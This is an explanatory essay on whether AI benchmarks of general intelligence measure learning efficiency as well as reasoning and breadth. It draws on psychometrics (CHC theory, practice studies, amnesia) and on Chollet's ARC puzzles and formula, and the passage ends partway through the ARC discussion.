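# Do AI Benchmarks for General Intelligence Measure Learning Efficiency as Well as Reasoning and Breadth?

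## What a test of general intelligence can measure

General intelligence is the capacity to handle a wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now try to measure it in machines, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that makes results comparable across systems. Many of these researchers are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system about as capable and versatile as a person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and, independently, to Shane Legg, who proposed it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's description of AGI included solving complex problems in many settings and learning to solve problems the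 system did not know about when it was created.

Most benchmarks measure only the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. That percentage may give no information about how quickly the model could learn something new.

### Reasoning, breadth and learning efficiency

Reasoning means drawing conclusions or finding rules from information already at hand. Task breadth is the range of tasks a system can perform. Learning efficiency is how much skill or knowledge a learner gains per unit of experience (data, trials or feedback).

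Breadth, reasoning and learning efficiency are different abilities, as three card players can illustrate. The first shows breadth by playing bridge, poker, cribbage and a dozen other games competently. The second knows only bridge, but he shows reasoning when he works out from the bidding and the first few tricks who holds the missing queen. The third is new to bridge, but she shows learning efficiency by playing as well after four hands as most newcomers do after forty. The first player may have needed years to learn each of her games, and the second may have stopped improving long ago, so their skill doesn't show that they learn efficiently.

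Learning and reasoning overlap. Someone who reasons well will learn more from each hand of cards, so any test of learning is partly a test of reasoning. Psychologists still treat the two as separate, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, and Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also list them as separate faculties.

How people and machines rank on learning efficiency can depend on whether experience is measured in time or in examples. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to equating intelligence with learning efficiency partly because AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, which would put people far below them. That comparison uses efficiency per hour, and using efficiency per example may reverse the ranking.

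### How a language model acquires knowledge

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, produces text by calculating with billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers first set these weights in pretraining, by adjusting them to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of data. They then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems, which changes the weights again. All of this training normally happens before a user gives the model a task.

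A model's weights usually stay fixed after release. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) observe that commercial assistants overwhelmingly leave the weights frozen for individual users and rely on context instead. The context is the model's current input, including instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. A model can improve at a task because of what its context contains, without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The improvement lasts as long as the material stays in the context.

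Notes and files can outlast a single conversation, but they depend on a harness, the software around a model. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares such software on medical tasks, defines a harness by three functions: building the model's context, executing its actions and stopping the run. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds storing state that carries over from one step to the next. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, documentation for Claude developers, describes a typical arrangement in which the model requests to create, read or edit a file and the developer's application executes the request. In a later session, the model reads the files back. Without such a store, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session of its hosted agents starts without anything the agent built up in earlier sessions.

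Pretraining is over by the time a new task appears. In-context learning can begin at once, and a harness can save notes for later use, though the notes affect the model only when they re-enter its context. Weight updates are also possible, but they require more resources, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning through context with learning through weight updates. The researchers gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks from four environments, such as fixing issues in one code repository or repairing faulty queries to one database. Tasks within an environment shared structure, so earlier tasks could help with later ones. They scored the model's first attempts at each task before letting those attempts enter its context or change its weights. With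 nothing carried over, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and adding weight updates through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, raised it to 51.6%. Context alone also helped more than weight updates alone. With old attempts in view, the model made fewer lookups but often skipped inspecting and checking the current task.

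*Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a similar effect with an external memory. The model Mistral Large received verdicts and corrections on its earlier work through that memory, and its success rate rose to 2.6 times that of a version with a fixed document store, although its weights did not change. A learning score of this kind measures the model and harness together, so the same model with a worse harness would look like a slower learner.

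Acquiring knowledge is also different from keeping it. Continual learning requires a system to do both across sessions after deployment, with skills as well as knowledge, and what is held only in context is easily lost. When a long conversation outgrows the available space, coding assistants commonly replace it with a summary, and later summarise the summary. Dennis and colleagues simulated three rounds of this on ten software conversations, then quizzed a small model on facts from the originals. It answered 90.1% of the questions correctly with the full conversation in context, 43.2% after one round of summary and new work, and 36.8% after three. When the researchers instead trained the facts into the model's weights, it answered 80.4% correctly with no context. Another model had written the conversations, and the training examples had the same format as the test questions, which probably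 raised the trained model's score. These limitations don't easily explain the drop after a single summary, however, and a test that stopped at the end of the first session would have missed it.

### Two systems with the same final score

Suppose two systems attempt the same kind of puzzle. System A gets 60% right at the start and 80% after ten practice trials. System B starts at 20% and also reaches 80% after ten trials. If each improves at a constant rate, A gains 2 percentage points per trial and B gains 6.

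| Measure | System A | System B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before practice | 60% | 20% | A |
| Score after ten trials | 80% | 80% | Tie |
| Gain | 20 points | 60 points | B |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 50% | 75% | B |
| Trials needed to reach 70% | 5 | 9 | A |

The fourth row, the normalised learning gain, is a ratio that adjusts for A having less room to improve. *Exploring Behavioral Patterns for Data-Driven Modeling of Learners' Individual Differences* applies it to students of the database language SQL. The last row is the time to threshold, a measure listed in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of how artificial agents carry skills from one task to another. The rows disagree even though each is calculated correctly. An employer who needs 70% accuracy as soon as possible should pick A, and a researcher who wants to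 know which system got more out of its ten trials should pick B.

A benchmark that reports only the final score would show a tie. A third system that scored 80% on both the first and tenth trials would tie with them too, even though it had learned nothing. A single final score therefore cannot show whether a system learned. The tester needs at least one more measurement, either of the same system before practice or of an identical copy that had no practice.

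Two measurements don't show how performance changed between them. Suppose B had jumped to 75% after two trials and risen slowly to 80% over the other eight. Its start, finish and gain would be unchanged, but it would now reach 70% before A. Only a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of experience, separates these cases. Chen describes two students whose curves have different shapes. One learns fast until 90% mastery and then slows down, while the other starts slowly but learns faster than the first above that level. Chen asks which of them is more intelligent and sees no way to decide. This is a good objection to ranking learners by one universal number, but a much weaker objection to a test that publishes the curve or fixes the target level in advance.

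Something like the A and B comparison appears among human students. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, analysed records from over 15,000 users of mathematics teaching software and found that students differed widely in what they knew at the start but very little in how fast they improved with practice. If that is right, ranking students by final score after equal practice mostly reproduces their ranking on the first day. Simpson and colleagues warn that the statistical model behind the finding is very new, and the estimated spread in learning rates depends on how much of each student's practice the analyst includes.

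### What the learner already had

We need to know the priors of both systems before concluding from System B's steep rise that it learns quickly. Priors are whatever a learner brings to a task before first encountering it. A Spanish speaker who reads Portuguese newspapers after a month has not shown more learning ability than a Japanese speaker who takes a year, because the Spanish speaker learned most of what was needed in childhood.

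Counting earlier experience can reverse a ranking. Suppose A had practised on 1,000 similar puzzles before the test and B on none. During the test, A needs 5 trials to reach 70% and B needs 9, but with earlier practice included, A's total is 1,005 and B's is still 9. The curriculum-learning survey calls the measure that excludes earlier training weak transfer and the one that includes it strong transfer. Either can be reasonable. A company choosing a product has no reason to care how much practice the system had, whereas a scientist comparing learners does. Anyone making a claim about efficiency therefore has to specify whether "experience" covers training, the task itself, or both.

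Language models have an enormous amount of earlier experience, and outsiders can rarely inspect it. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers typically compare models on final performance, without limiting how much relevant training data each one has used. Its example is the bandit problem, a standard exercise in which a player discovers by trial which of several options pays best. This used to be a sensible test of learning, but many models have now absorbed a good strategy for it from their training data, so a strong result may be recall. This is why François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring skills, takes account of priors as well as experience.

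Wang and colleagues used guessing games to try to separate what a model learns from play from what it already knows. They compared a strategy that a model wrote from the rules alone with one it wrote after five rounds of play. In Twenty Questions, the rules-only strategy lowered the scores of all three models tested compared with playing without a strategy, while the strategy based on experience raised them by 4% to 6%. Including the rules-only strategy makes it more credible that the rounds of play caused the improvement, but it doesn't make comparisons between models fair, since each still had its own pretraining.

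A more common safeguard is the held-out test, whose items the developers did not use in training. Ideally the items are also private, so that nobody can train on them later. Burnell and colleagues recommend this because many good benchmarks are fully public. The risk is contamination, which is exposure during training to the test items or to material so similar that the items are no longer novel. Contamination inflates a system's starting score, which can then be mistaken for evidence of reasoning or very fast learning. Private items reduce this risk but do not remove it, because practice on a familiar type of puzzle still helps with new puzzles of that type.

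A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, provides a reference point for models' scores. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions and tools, and they propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Actual baselines often fall short of this standard. Wang and colleagues, for example, recruited eight people, who improved faster and more steadily than the models of the time. To support a claim about learning, a baseline should include people's progress as well as their final scores. It should be interpreted with the understanding that people, like models, bring prior knowledge to the tasks, including what they learned from years of school and a lifetime of experience with physical objects.

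Nearly every benchmark for general intelligence requires some reasoning, so the differences that matter for learning lie elsewhere. Four questions bring them out:

1. Does the test vary or count experience? It might compare a system with and without practice, plot a learning curve, or count the examples or actions needed to reach a given level.
2. Does it control for priors? Private items help, as do tasks that draw only on knowledge all the test-takers share, and limits on training data.
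3. Does it check retention, by returning to the new skill or knowledge after a delay, in a new session, or after other material has come in between?
4. How broad is it? Fast learning in one family of puzzles may not carry over to languages, tools or office work.

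## Learning and reasoning in human intelligence tests

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed early intelligence tests in France partly to assess how well pupils could learn, as Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2009) point out in *Associative learning predicts intelligence above and beyond working memory and processing speed*. Most later tests have no learning phase. The test-taker solves a puzzle or defines a word once, then moves on to the next item. Many psychologists saw no need to test learning separately because they regarded intelligence and the ability to learn as the same thing, as Stake (1961) documents in *Learning Parameters, Aptitudes, and Achievements*. Researchers who observed people learning found that the two were less closely related than this view implied.

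### Fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called g, for general intelligence. They find such factors through factor analysis, which reduces a table of correlations among test scores to a few underlying dimensions. If vocabulary scores correlate more strongly with general-knowledge scores than with puzzle scores, vocabulary and general knowledge will share a factor. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly the test is related to that factor.

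Raymond Cattell divided mental ability into two kinds. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A standard measure of it is Raven's matrices. Each item is a 3-by-3 grid of geometric patterns with one missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it. Crystallized ability is acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary and facts, together with skill in using it. In later life, people typically get worse at new puzzles but keep their vocabulary.

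According to Cattell's investment theory, people build up crystallized knowledge by investing fluid ability in learning. A vocabulary score would then reflect past learning, and a matrices score would indicate capacity for more, but neither test involves observing anyone learn. The theory has little direct support. *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie et al., 2026) cites a 2004 analysis by Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle, perhaps the most thorough test so far, which found evidence against it. Even if the theory were right, a large vocabulary could come from fast learning or from growing up in a home with many books.

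### Learning efficiency in the CHC model

Cattell's former student John Horn extended the two abilities into a longer list. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data and arranged the resulting abilities in three levels. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model merges the two schemes, with g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most definitions in this table follow *Beyond individual tests* (Caemmerer, Reynolds and Keith, 2023), but the one for retrieval fluency follows Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew's 2018 account of the theory.

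| Broad ability | What it covers | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving new problems that have no automatic answer | Completing a pattern |
| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Language and knowledge from school and the surrounding culture | Defining words |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Holding and manipulating information in immediate awareness | Repeating digits backwards |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing simple, repetitive tasks quickly and accurately | Crossing out the highest number in each row |
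| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Learning new information, storing it and retrieving it later | Learning pairs of unrelated words |
| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Producing stored words or ideas quickly | Naming as many animals as possible in a minute |

Until 2018 the model had one broad ability, long-term storage and retrieval, in place of the last two. Schneider and McGrew split it because people who are good at getting material into memory are not necessarily good at getting it out. For example, naming as many animals as possible in a minute tests how quickly people recall words they learned in childhood, and requires no new learning. Carroll had already separated a memory-and-learning factor from a retrieval factor, so the split partly restored his arrangement.

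Psychologists measure learning efficiency with three main kinds of task. In paired-associate learning, the examiner teaches arbitrary links, for example between symbols and words, and then checks how many the person remembers. In story recall, the person hears a short story and retells it. In repeated study and test, the examiner reads out a list, asks the person to recall as much of it as possible, and repeats this several times with the same list. The list is too long to hold in mind, because a short one would test working memory instead. Many of these tasks test recall again after perhaps half an hour.

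These tasks do fairly well on the first three of the four questions about learning tests. The examiner controls the number of exposures, and a delayed test checks retention, though only over a short period. Arbitrary pairs limit the influence of prior knowledge, but a story about fishing will still be easier for someone who fishes. The tasks are weaker on breadth, since nearly everything the person learns is a list, a set of pairs or a story.

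Caemmerer and her colleagues pooled data from 3,927 young people aged 6 to 18, covering 66 subtests from six intelligence batteries. Learning efficiency predicted their writing skills but not their mathematics, while fluid reasoning predicted mathematics but not writing. This would be hard to explain if the two abilities were the same. Caemmerer and her colleagues also note that the Wechsler tests, the most familiar IQ tests, do not measure learning efficiency.

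### Practice gains and intelligence scores

The simplest way to study learning ability is to let people practise and see who improves most. *The Relation Between Abilities and Improvement with Practice* (Woodrow, 1938) reported on 56 people who practised seven tasks for 39 days. The tasks included adding rows of numbers, solving anagrams, estimating lengths and crossing out letters by a set of rules. Everyone also took standard intelligence tests, and a factor analysis produced one factor that resembled general intelligence.

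Improvement was almost unrelated to that factor. For six of the seven tasks, the gains had loadings on it between −0.21 and 0.01. The exception, at 0.35, was the letter task, in which the instruction for each vowel depended on the letters around it. Woodrow also found no factor common to all the gains, so there was no sign of a general ability to improve. In a 1946 paper that Stake summarises, Woodrow fitted curves to people's practice records and used the steepest slope to measure learning. The slopes were not closely related to intelligence scores either, and even on two parallel versions of a task, people's learning rates correlated at only 0.36.

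One possible explanation is that gain scores are unreliable. Both of the scores behind a gain contain some error. If both tests have reliability *r* (the share of the variation in scores that is not error), their scores correlate at *c* and the spread of scores is the same on both, then:

reliability of the gain = (*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Even when two tests each have a reliability of 0.9, if their scores correlate at 0.8, the gain from one to the other has a reliability of only 0.5, so half of the variation in measured gains is noise. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what they have in common but keeps the errors of both.

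Unreliability probably doesn't explain Woodrow's result, though. He averaged scores over several days at each end of the practice period, which raised their reliability to about 0.94. If initial and final scores correlated at 0.7, the gains would have a reliability of 0.8, and a true correlation of 0.5 between gains and intelligence would still appear as roughly 0.45. The unit of measurement is a more serious problem. As Woodrow recognised, going from 90 to 95 correct answers may take a greater increase in ability than going from 40 to 45, so raw gains can understate the progress of people who start high.

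Most of his tasks were simple and speeded, and Stake objected that they required little beyond perceptual speed and skill with numbers. His results therefore show only that improvement at simple, repetitive tasks is nearly independent of intelligence scores.

Woodrow considered it more important that the abilities behind a performance changed as people practised. For example, the loading of adding rows of numbers on what was probably a numerical factor rose from 0.24 at the start of practice to 0.73 at the end. The beginning and end of a learning curve may therefore measure partly different things, even when the task and the scoring stay the same.

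Stake used harder material, giving 240 schoolchildren in Atlanta twelve short learning tasks. They could solve half of the tasks by memorising and half by discovering a relationship. In one task, a child pressed buttons to find which words went together, and a light and a chime marked each correct answer. Stake fitted a curve to each child's results on each task to estimate how many errors the child would make in total before mastering it. Children with higher IQs tended to make fewer errors, with typical correlations from 0.1 for a maze to 0.6 for a list of adjectives.

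Total errors partly reflect how well a child starts. The curvature of the learning curve comes closer to measuring the rate of improvement, and it typically correlated less strongly with IQ, between 0.1 and 0.4. On most tasks the two measures were so closely related that Stake could hardly tell children who learned fast from children who started well. He concluded that the children showed no general learning ability beyond what an ordinary intelligence test measures.

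### Learning arbitrary pairs

Kaufman and his colleagues avoided the problem of unequal starting points by using material that nobody could know in advance. They tested 169 students aged 16 to 18 at a selective college in Cambridge, England. In the easier of two tasks, the students saw 30 pairs of words, tried to supply the second word of each pair, saw the correct answer, and repeated the cycle three more times. In the harder task, each of ten words had three partners, and the right one depended on whether the student pressed A, B or C. The number of words recalled after equal study is also the amount learned, because everyone started from zero and there is no starting score to subtract.

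Average recall rose from 12 to 26 out of 30 on the easier task and from 3 to 19 on the harder one. The researchers combined the two tasks into a single learning factor, leaving out the first round of each because those rounds were too hard for the students to distinguish reliably between them. They estimated g from Raven's matrices, a verbal reasoning test and a mental rotation test. Learning correlated with g at 0.45, compared with 0.48 for working memory and 0.38 for processing speed. Each of the three contributed independently, and together they accounted for 40% of the variation in g.

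A correlation of 0.45 means that the two factors share about a fifth of their variation, so they are related but clearly distinct. The exact figure is less certain, because the study used only one working-memory test and some of what appears to be learning may be working memory. The participants were also students at one selective college, who vary less than people in general. Kaufman and colleagues think earlier studies found weak links or none because their learning tasks were too easy, but in their own data the simple pairs were related to g almost as strongly as the harder task.

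It is harder to establish whether learning improves reasoning or reasoning improves learning. *Contributions of associative learning to age and individual differences in fluid intelligence* (Tamez, Myerson and Hale) analyses data from adults aged 30 to 80. The data fitted a model in which working memory affects learning, and learning in turn affects fluid reasoning, but a good fit doesn't rule out the reverse order. PsyPost's *Reasoning and memory skills build on each other in growing children* describes a study that followed the same children for three years. Children whose reasoning improved more than expected did better on memory for associations the next year, and those whose memory improved more than expected did better on reasoning.

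### Amnesia with a normal IQ

Brain injuries can sometimes show whether learning or reasoning could survive the loss of the other, which correlations among healthy people cannot establish. In 1953 a surgeon operated on a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, removing tissue around the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. The operation left the patient, whom researchers called H.M., unable to form lasting memories of most new facts and events.

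His IQ after the operation was 112, according to PBS's *The Man Who Couldn't Remember*, compared with an average of about 100. Skotko et al. (2004) describe his memory for knowledge from before 1953 as normal and his ability to acquire more as profoundly impaired. An intelligence test made up of puzzles and vocabulary would not have revealed this impairment.

H.M. could still learn some things. In mirror tracing, a person draws around a shape while seeing it only in a mirror, which is awkward at first and gets easier with practice. *The Nature of Amnesia* recounts that H.M.'s errors fell over three days, although he had no memory of having done the task. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease learned this skill as well as healthy people did, and H.M. still had it a year later. But Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) report that he learned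 even very simple mazes extremely slowly, though he retained something of them if the sequence of turns was short enough to hold in his immediate memory.

H.M.'s case is much stronger evidence that learning and reasoning are separate than a modest correlation between them, because it shows that reasoning can continue after most lasting learning of facts has stopped. It also shows that learning is not a single ability, and Google DeepMind's framework for AI likewise lists several kinds of learning. But H.M. had 27 years of ordinary learning before his memory loss, so his case doesn't show whether anyone could develop normal reasoning without lasting memory.

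### Teaching during the test

In ordinary intelligence tests the examiner may not help, but in dynamic testing the examiner teaches during the test and scores how well the person responds. The idea draws heavily on the work of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, who argued that two children with the same unaided score may differ in what they can do with help. Reuven Feuerstein later developed such tests in Israel for immigrant children, because he believed their low scores on ordinary tests reflected missed opportunities to learn.

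Tests of learning commonly use one of two designs. In the first, children take a test, have a lesson and take a second test, and the score is often their gain. In the second, the tester gives hints in a fixed order, from a vague nudge to a full demonstration, and counts how many the child needs. Ann Brown and Joseph Campione, who developed the hint method in the United States, also counted the hints children needed on altered versions of the problem, which helps distinguish children who understood the principle from those who memorised a solution.

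The hint count is close to a direct measure of learning efficiency, since it measures how much help a learner needs to reach a fixed standard. It also doesn't require subtracting one score from another. The test-lesson-test design does, so it has all the problems of gain scores, and the lesson adds more. If the examiner adapts the lesson to each child, differences in gain may partly reflect differences in teaching. If everyone gets the same lesson, it will suit some children better than others. Neither design removes the influence of priors.

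### Objections to the factors

Factors describe differences between people, so a process that works equally well in everyone does not appear as a factor. For example, lungs are necessary for running, but the number of lungs would not appear as a factor in athletic performance because almost everybody has two. Similarly, if students improve at nearly the same rate, as Simpson and colleagues found with mathematics software, a factor analysis could miss learning rate almost entirely even though every student was learning.

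A factor also doesn't have to correspond to anything in the brain. In the mutualism model, which Sarraf and colleagues discuss, mental abilities strengthen one another as they develop, and g summarizes the result but doesn't cause it. The study of children's memory and reasoning fits this model well. We therefore can't infer a separate mental mechanism from a CHC factor. This objection doesn't affect the evidence from amnesia, which comes from damage to a mechanism and doesn't depend on factor analysis.

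Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom (2019) argue in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* that the CHC model combines two incompatible theories, since Carroll put g at the top of his hierarchy of abilities and Horn denied that it existed. They also argue that once analysts account for g, most broad-ability scores contain too little additional reliable information to justify interpreting a person's profile of strengths and weaknesses. Caemmerer and colleagues, who work within the CHC model, provide independent support for part of this critique. They report that fluid reasoning is often statistically indistinguishable from g.

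If Canivez and Youngstrom are right, a psychologist should be wary of telling a particular child that she reasons well but learns poorly. Their criticism is also relevant to the Center for AI Safety's AGI score, which takes its categories from CHC. It is a weaker objection to the tasks themselves, because learning thirty word pairs and completing a matrix are different activities whichever factor model is best. A tester who wants to know about both has to measure both.

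The last objection is that reasoning tests already involve learning. Raven's matrices draw on a small set of rules, so someone who works out a rule on an early item can reuse it on later ones. Working out the rule also means learning something new from a few examples. This overlap probably accounts for some of the correlation that Kaufman and colleagues found. But what a person learns while solving a matrix only has to last until the end of the test, and a high score doesn't show how much practice the person would need to master a new skill or whether they would still have it the next day. H.M. had a good IQ despite his failing memory, which would be impossible if reasoning tests measured lasting learning.

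### Why the structure may not carry over to machines

A factor structure found in one population may not fit another. Stake checked for this even among schoolchildren in one city. He calculated the correlations separately for Black and white pupils before combining them, and found that the patterns generally matched. He treated the results of one task as highly questionable, partly because its pattern did not match. Applying factors found in humans to AI systems is a much bigger leap and needs at least the same check.

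There are good reasons to expect a different result for language models. Vocabulary is evidence of how efficiently people learn because they all have limited time to pick up words, and those who share a language and a school system meet many of the same ones. A language model's vocabulary depends mainly on its training data, so it is weak evidence of how efficiently the model would learn from a few new examples. Models also differ in ways that people do not, such as size and training computation. If larger models do better on nearly every test, the scores will produce a strong general factor even if the tests do not draw on a common ability.

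The same task can also test different abilities in people and language models. A person who studies thirty word pairs has to remember them, but a language model may still have the list in its context and can look up each answer. To make the task comparable, the tester would have to remove the list before asking the questions. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes would then have no record of the pairs, however well it reasons.

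Researchers could run a factor analysis on AI systems, but the result would describe only the systems they included, and a new training method could change it within a year. The human evidence is more useful as a reason to measure learning separately from reasoning. Reasoning scores only moderately predict learning even in people, who have broadly similar brains and comparable amounts of experience. In machines, the relationship could be stronger, weaker or absent.

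## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: inferring a rule from a few examples

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a definition of intelligence based on how efficiently a system learns, along with a set of grid puzzles to test it, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). These puzzles became the benchmark ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The score is the percentage of puzzles solved and, unlike Chollet's definition, doesn't account for priors. The best systems now solve about nine in ten ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is good evidence that they can reason about unfamiliar patterns but much weaker evidence that they learn efficiently.

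### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence because developers can "buy" it. They can write the necessary knowledge into the system, as IBM's engineers did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or supply enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, for example, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

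In the extreme case, a lookup table with unlimited training data could play any video game well. It would store a good response to every situation in that data and handle a new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. But no amount of data would make it better at learning a different game.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it, and could probably have learned something else. A machine's chess skill doesn't support the same inference, because it may have come from its programmers or from millions of practice games.

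### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a scope, the set of tasks being compared, with respect to priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. He puts the last three on one scale using algorithmic complexity, which measures information by the length of computer programs. *H*(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s*. *H*(*s* | *t*) is the same length when the program can consult *t*, so it is small if *t* already contains most of *s*.

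Let *S* be the shortest program that performs a task to the required standard.

- Priors (*P*) are the share of *S* that the system already has before it starts training on the task: *P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | starting system)] / *H*(*S*).
- Experience (*E*) is the relevant information that training offers and the system has not yet absorbed, added up over all the steps of training: *E* = Σ [*H*(*S* | current system) − *H*(*S* | current system, new data)] / *H*(*S*).
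- Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) is the share of *S* that is still missing when one has both the starting system and the shortest program that would have been perfect during training: *GD* = *H*(*S* | training program, starting system) / *H*(*S*).

A task has generalisation difficulty, in Chollet's sense, when the simplest rule that worked in training fails on later cases. He illustrates this with labelled points on a line. A learner sees "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly.

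The formula combines these quantities as follows:

intelligence = average over all tasks in the scope of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p* · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the required level of skill and *ω* is the value the tester places on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each. A system that reaches the level only half the time therefore gets about half the credit.

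Suppose *S* is 100 bits long, *ω* · *θ* equals 1, and three systems are certain to reach the required skill. Systems X and Y each start with 20 of the 100 bits. Every round of practice presents the same 30 further bits. X absorbs them all in one round, while Y needs three rounds, absorbing 10 bits in each. For each round, the formula counts against Y the bits presented that it had not yet absorbed, which are 30, then 20, then 10. The remaining 50 bits are in neither the priors nor the practice, so X and Y both have to work them out themselves. System Z has no practice, because its developers built in 90 of the 100 bits.

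| System | Priors (*P*) | Experience (*E*) | Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

All three end with the same skill, but the formula ranks X above Y because X needed less experience, and ranks Z far below both because most of its skill came from its developers' work.

For a language model, priors are all the information relevant to the task that is in its weights before it is given the task, including what it learned in pretraining. Having learned a million recipes would barely reduce the credit a model gets for solving a grid puzzle, because recipes are almost irrelevant to it.

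Nobody can calculate the formula for a real system, because no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program. Chollet therefore recommends an approximation, in which the tester chooses systems with similar priors, fixes the tasks and the level of skill, and compares how much experience each system needs to reach that level. He doesn't present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence, which is enough to justify measuring it.

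### Legg and Hutter's alternative

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formal definition, which they called universal intelligence. It adds up the reward that an agent can expect to collect in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments:

universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−*K*) · *V*

*V* is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Learning matters because a slow learner misses reward while it learns, and no agent could start with detailed knowledge of every environment. But reward earned through built-in knowledge counts fully toward the sum. In any single environment, System Z would do at least as well as System X, and probably better, since it could start collecting reward immediately.

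Chollet mainly objects to measuring intelligence on one absolute scale. He argues that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one, even though the two problems are computationally similar. He therefore wants to measure AI on tasks that matter to people, with people as the reference. The result then depends on the choice of tasks, but any practical version of Legg and Hutter's measure also requires choosing environments, because their sum over all environments is impossible to calculate.

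### How an ARC puzzle works

Each ARC puzzle has a few demonstrations, usually about three, and one or more test inputs. A demonstration consists of an input grid and the output grid that results from applying a hidden rule to it. The grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours and language models usually receive as digits. One of Chollet's examples has a diagonal line and a red obstacle. A solver might proceed like this:

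1. Compare the first input with its output, and notice that the output has a longer line.
2. Guess a rule, such as "extend the line to the edge of the grid".
3. Check the guess against every demonstration, and find that it fails wherever the line meets the red obstacle.
4. Revise the rule to "extend the line, and make it rebound when it hits red".
5. Apply the revised rule to the test input and construct the whole output grid, including its height and width.

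An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right. Solvers originally had three attempts per test input and now have two. Every puzzle has a different rule. The designers wrote most of the original puzzles by hand because someone could reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

The puzzles use no words or facts about the world. They assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which children acquire very early: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled exactly what belongs on this list.

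ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles require longer chains of reasoning, with several rules that interact or apply in sequence. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The foundation, which Chollet started with Mike Knoop, runs the benchmarks and their annual competition.

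*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. Each puzzle it kept can therefore be solved by some ordinary people, but one person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

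### Learning or inductive reasoning?

Each ARC puzzle gives all test-takers the same experience, a few demonstrations of a rule that is supposed to be new to them, and they are scored on what they can do afterwards. Kaufman and colleagues' word-pair tasks work the same way. If all test-takers have equal priors, then accuracy after equal experience is a fair way to rank them on learning efficiency.

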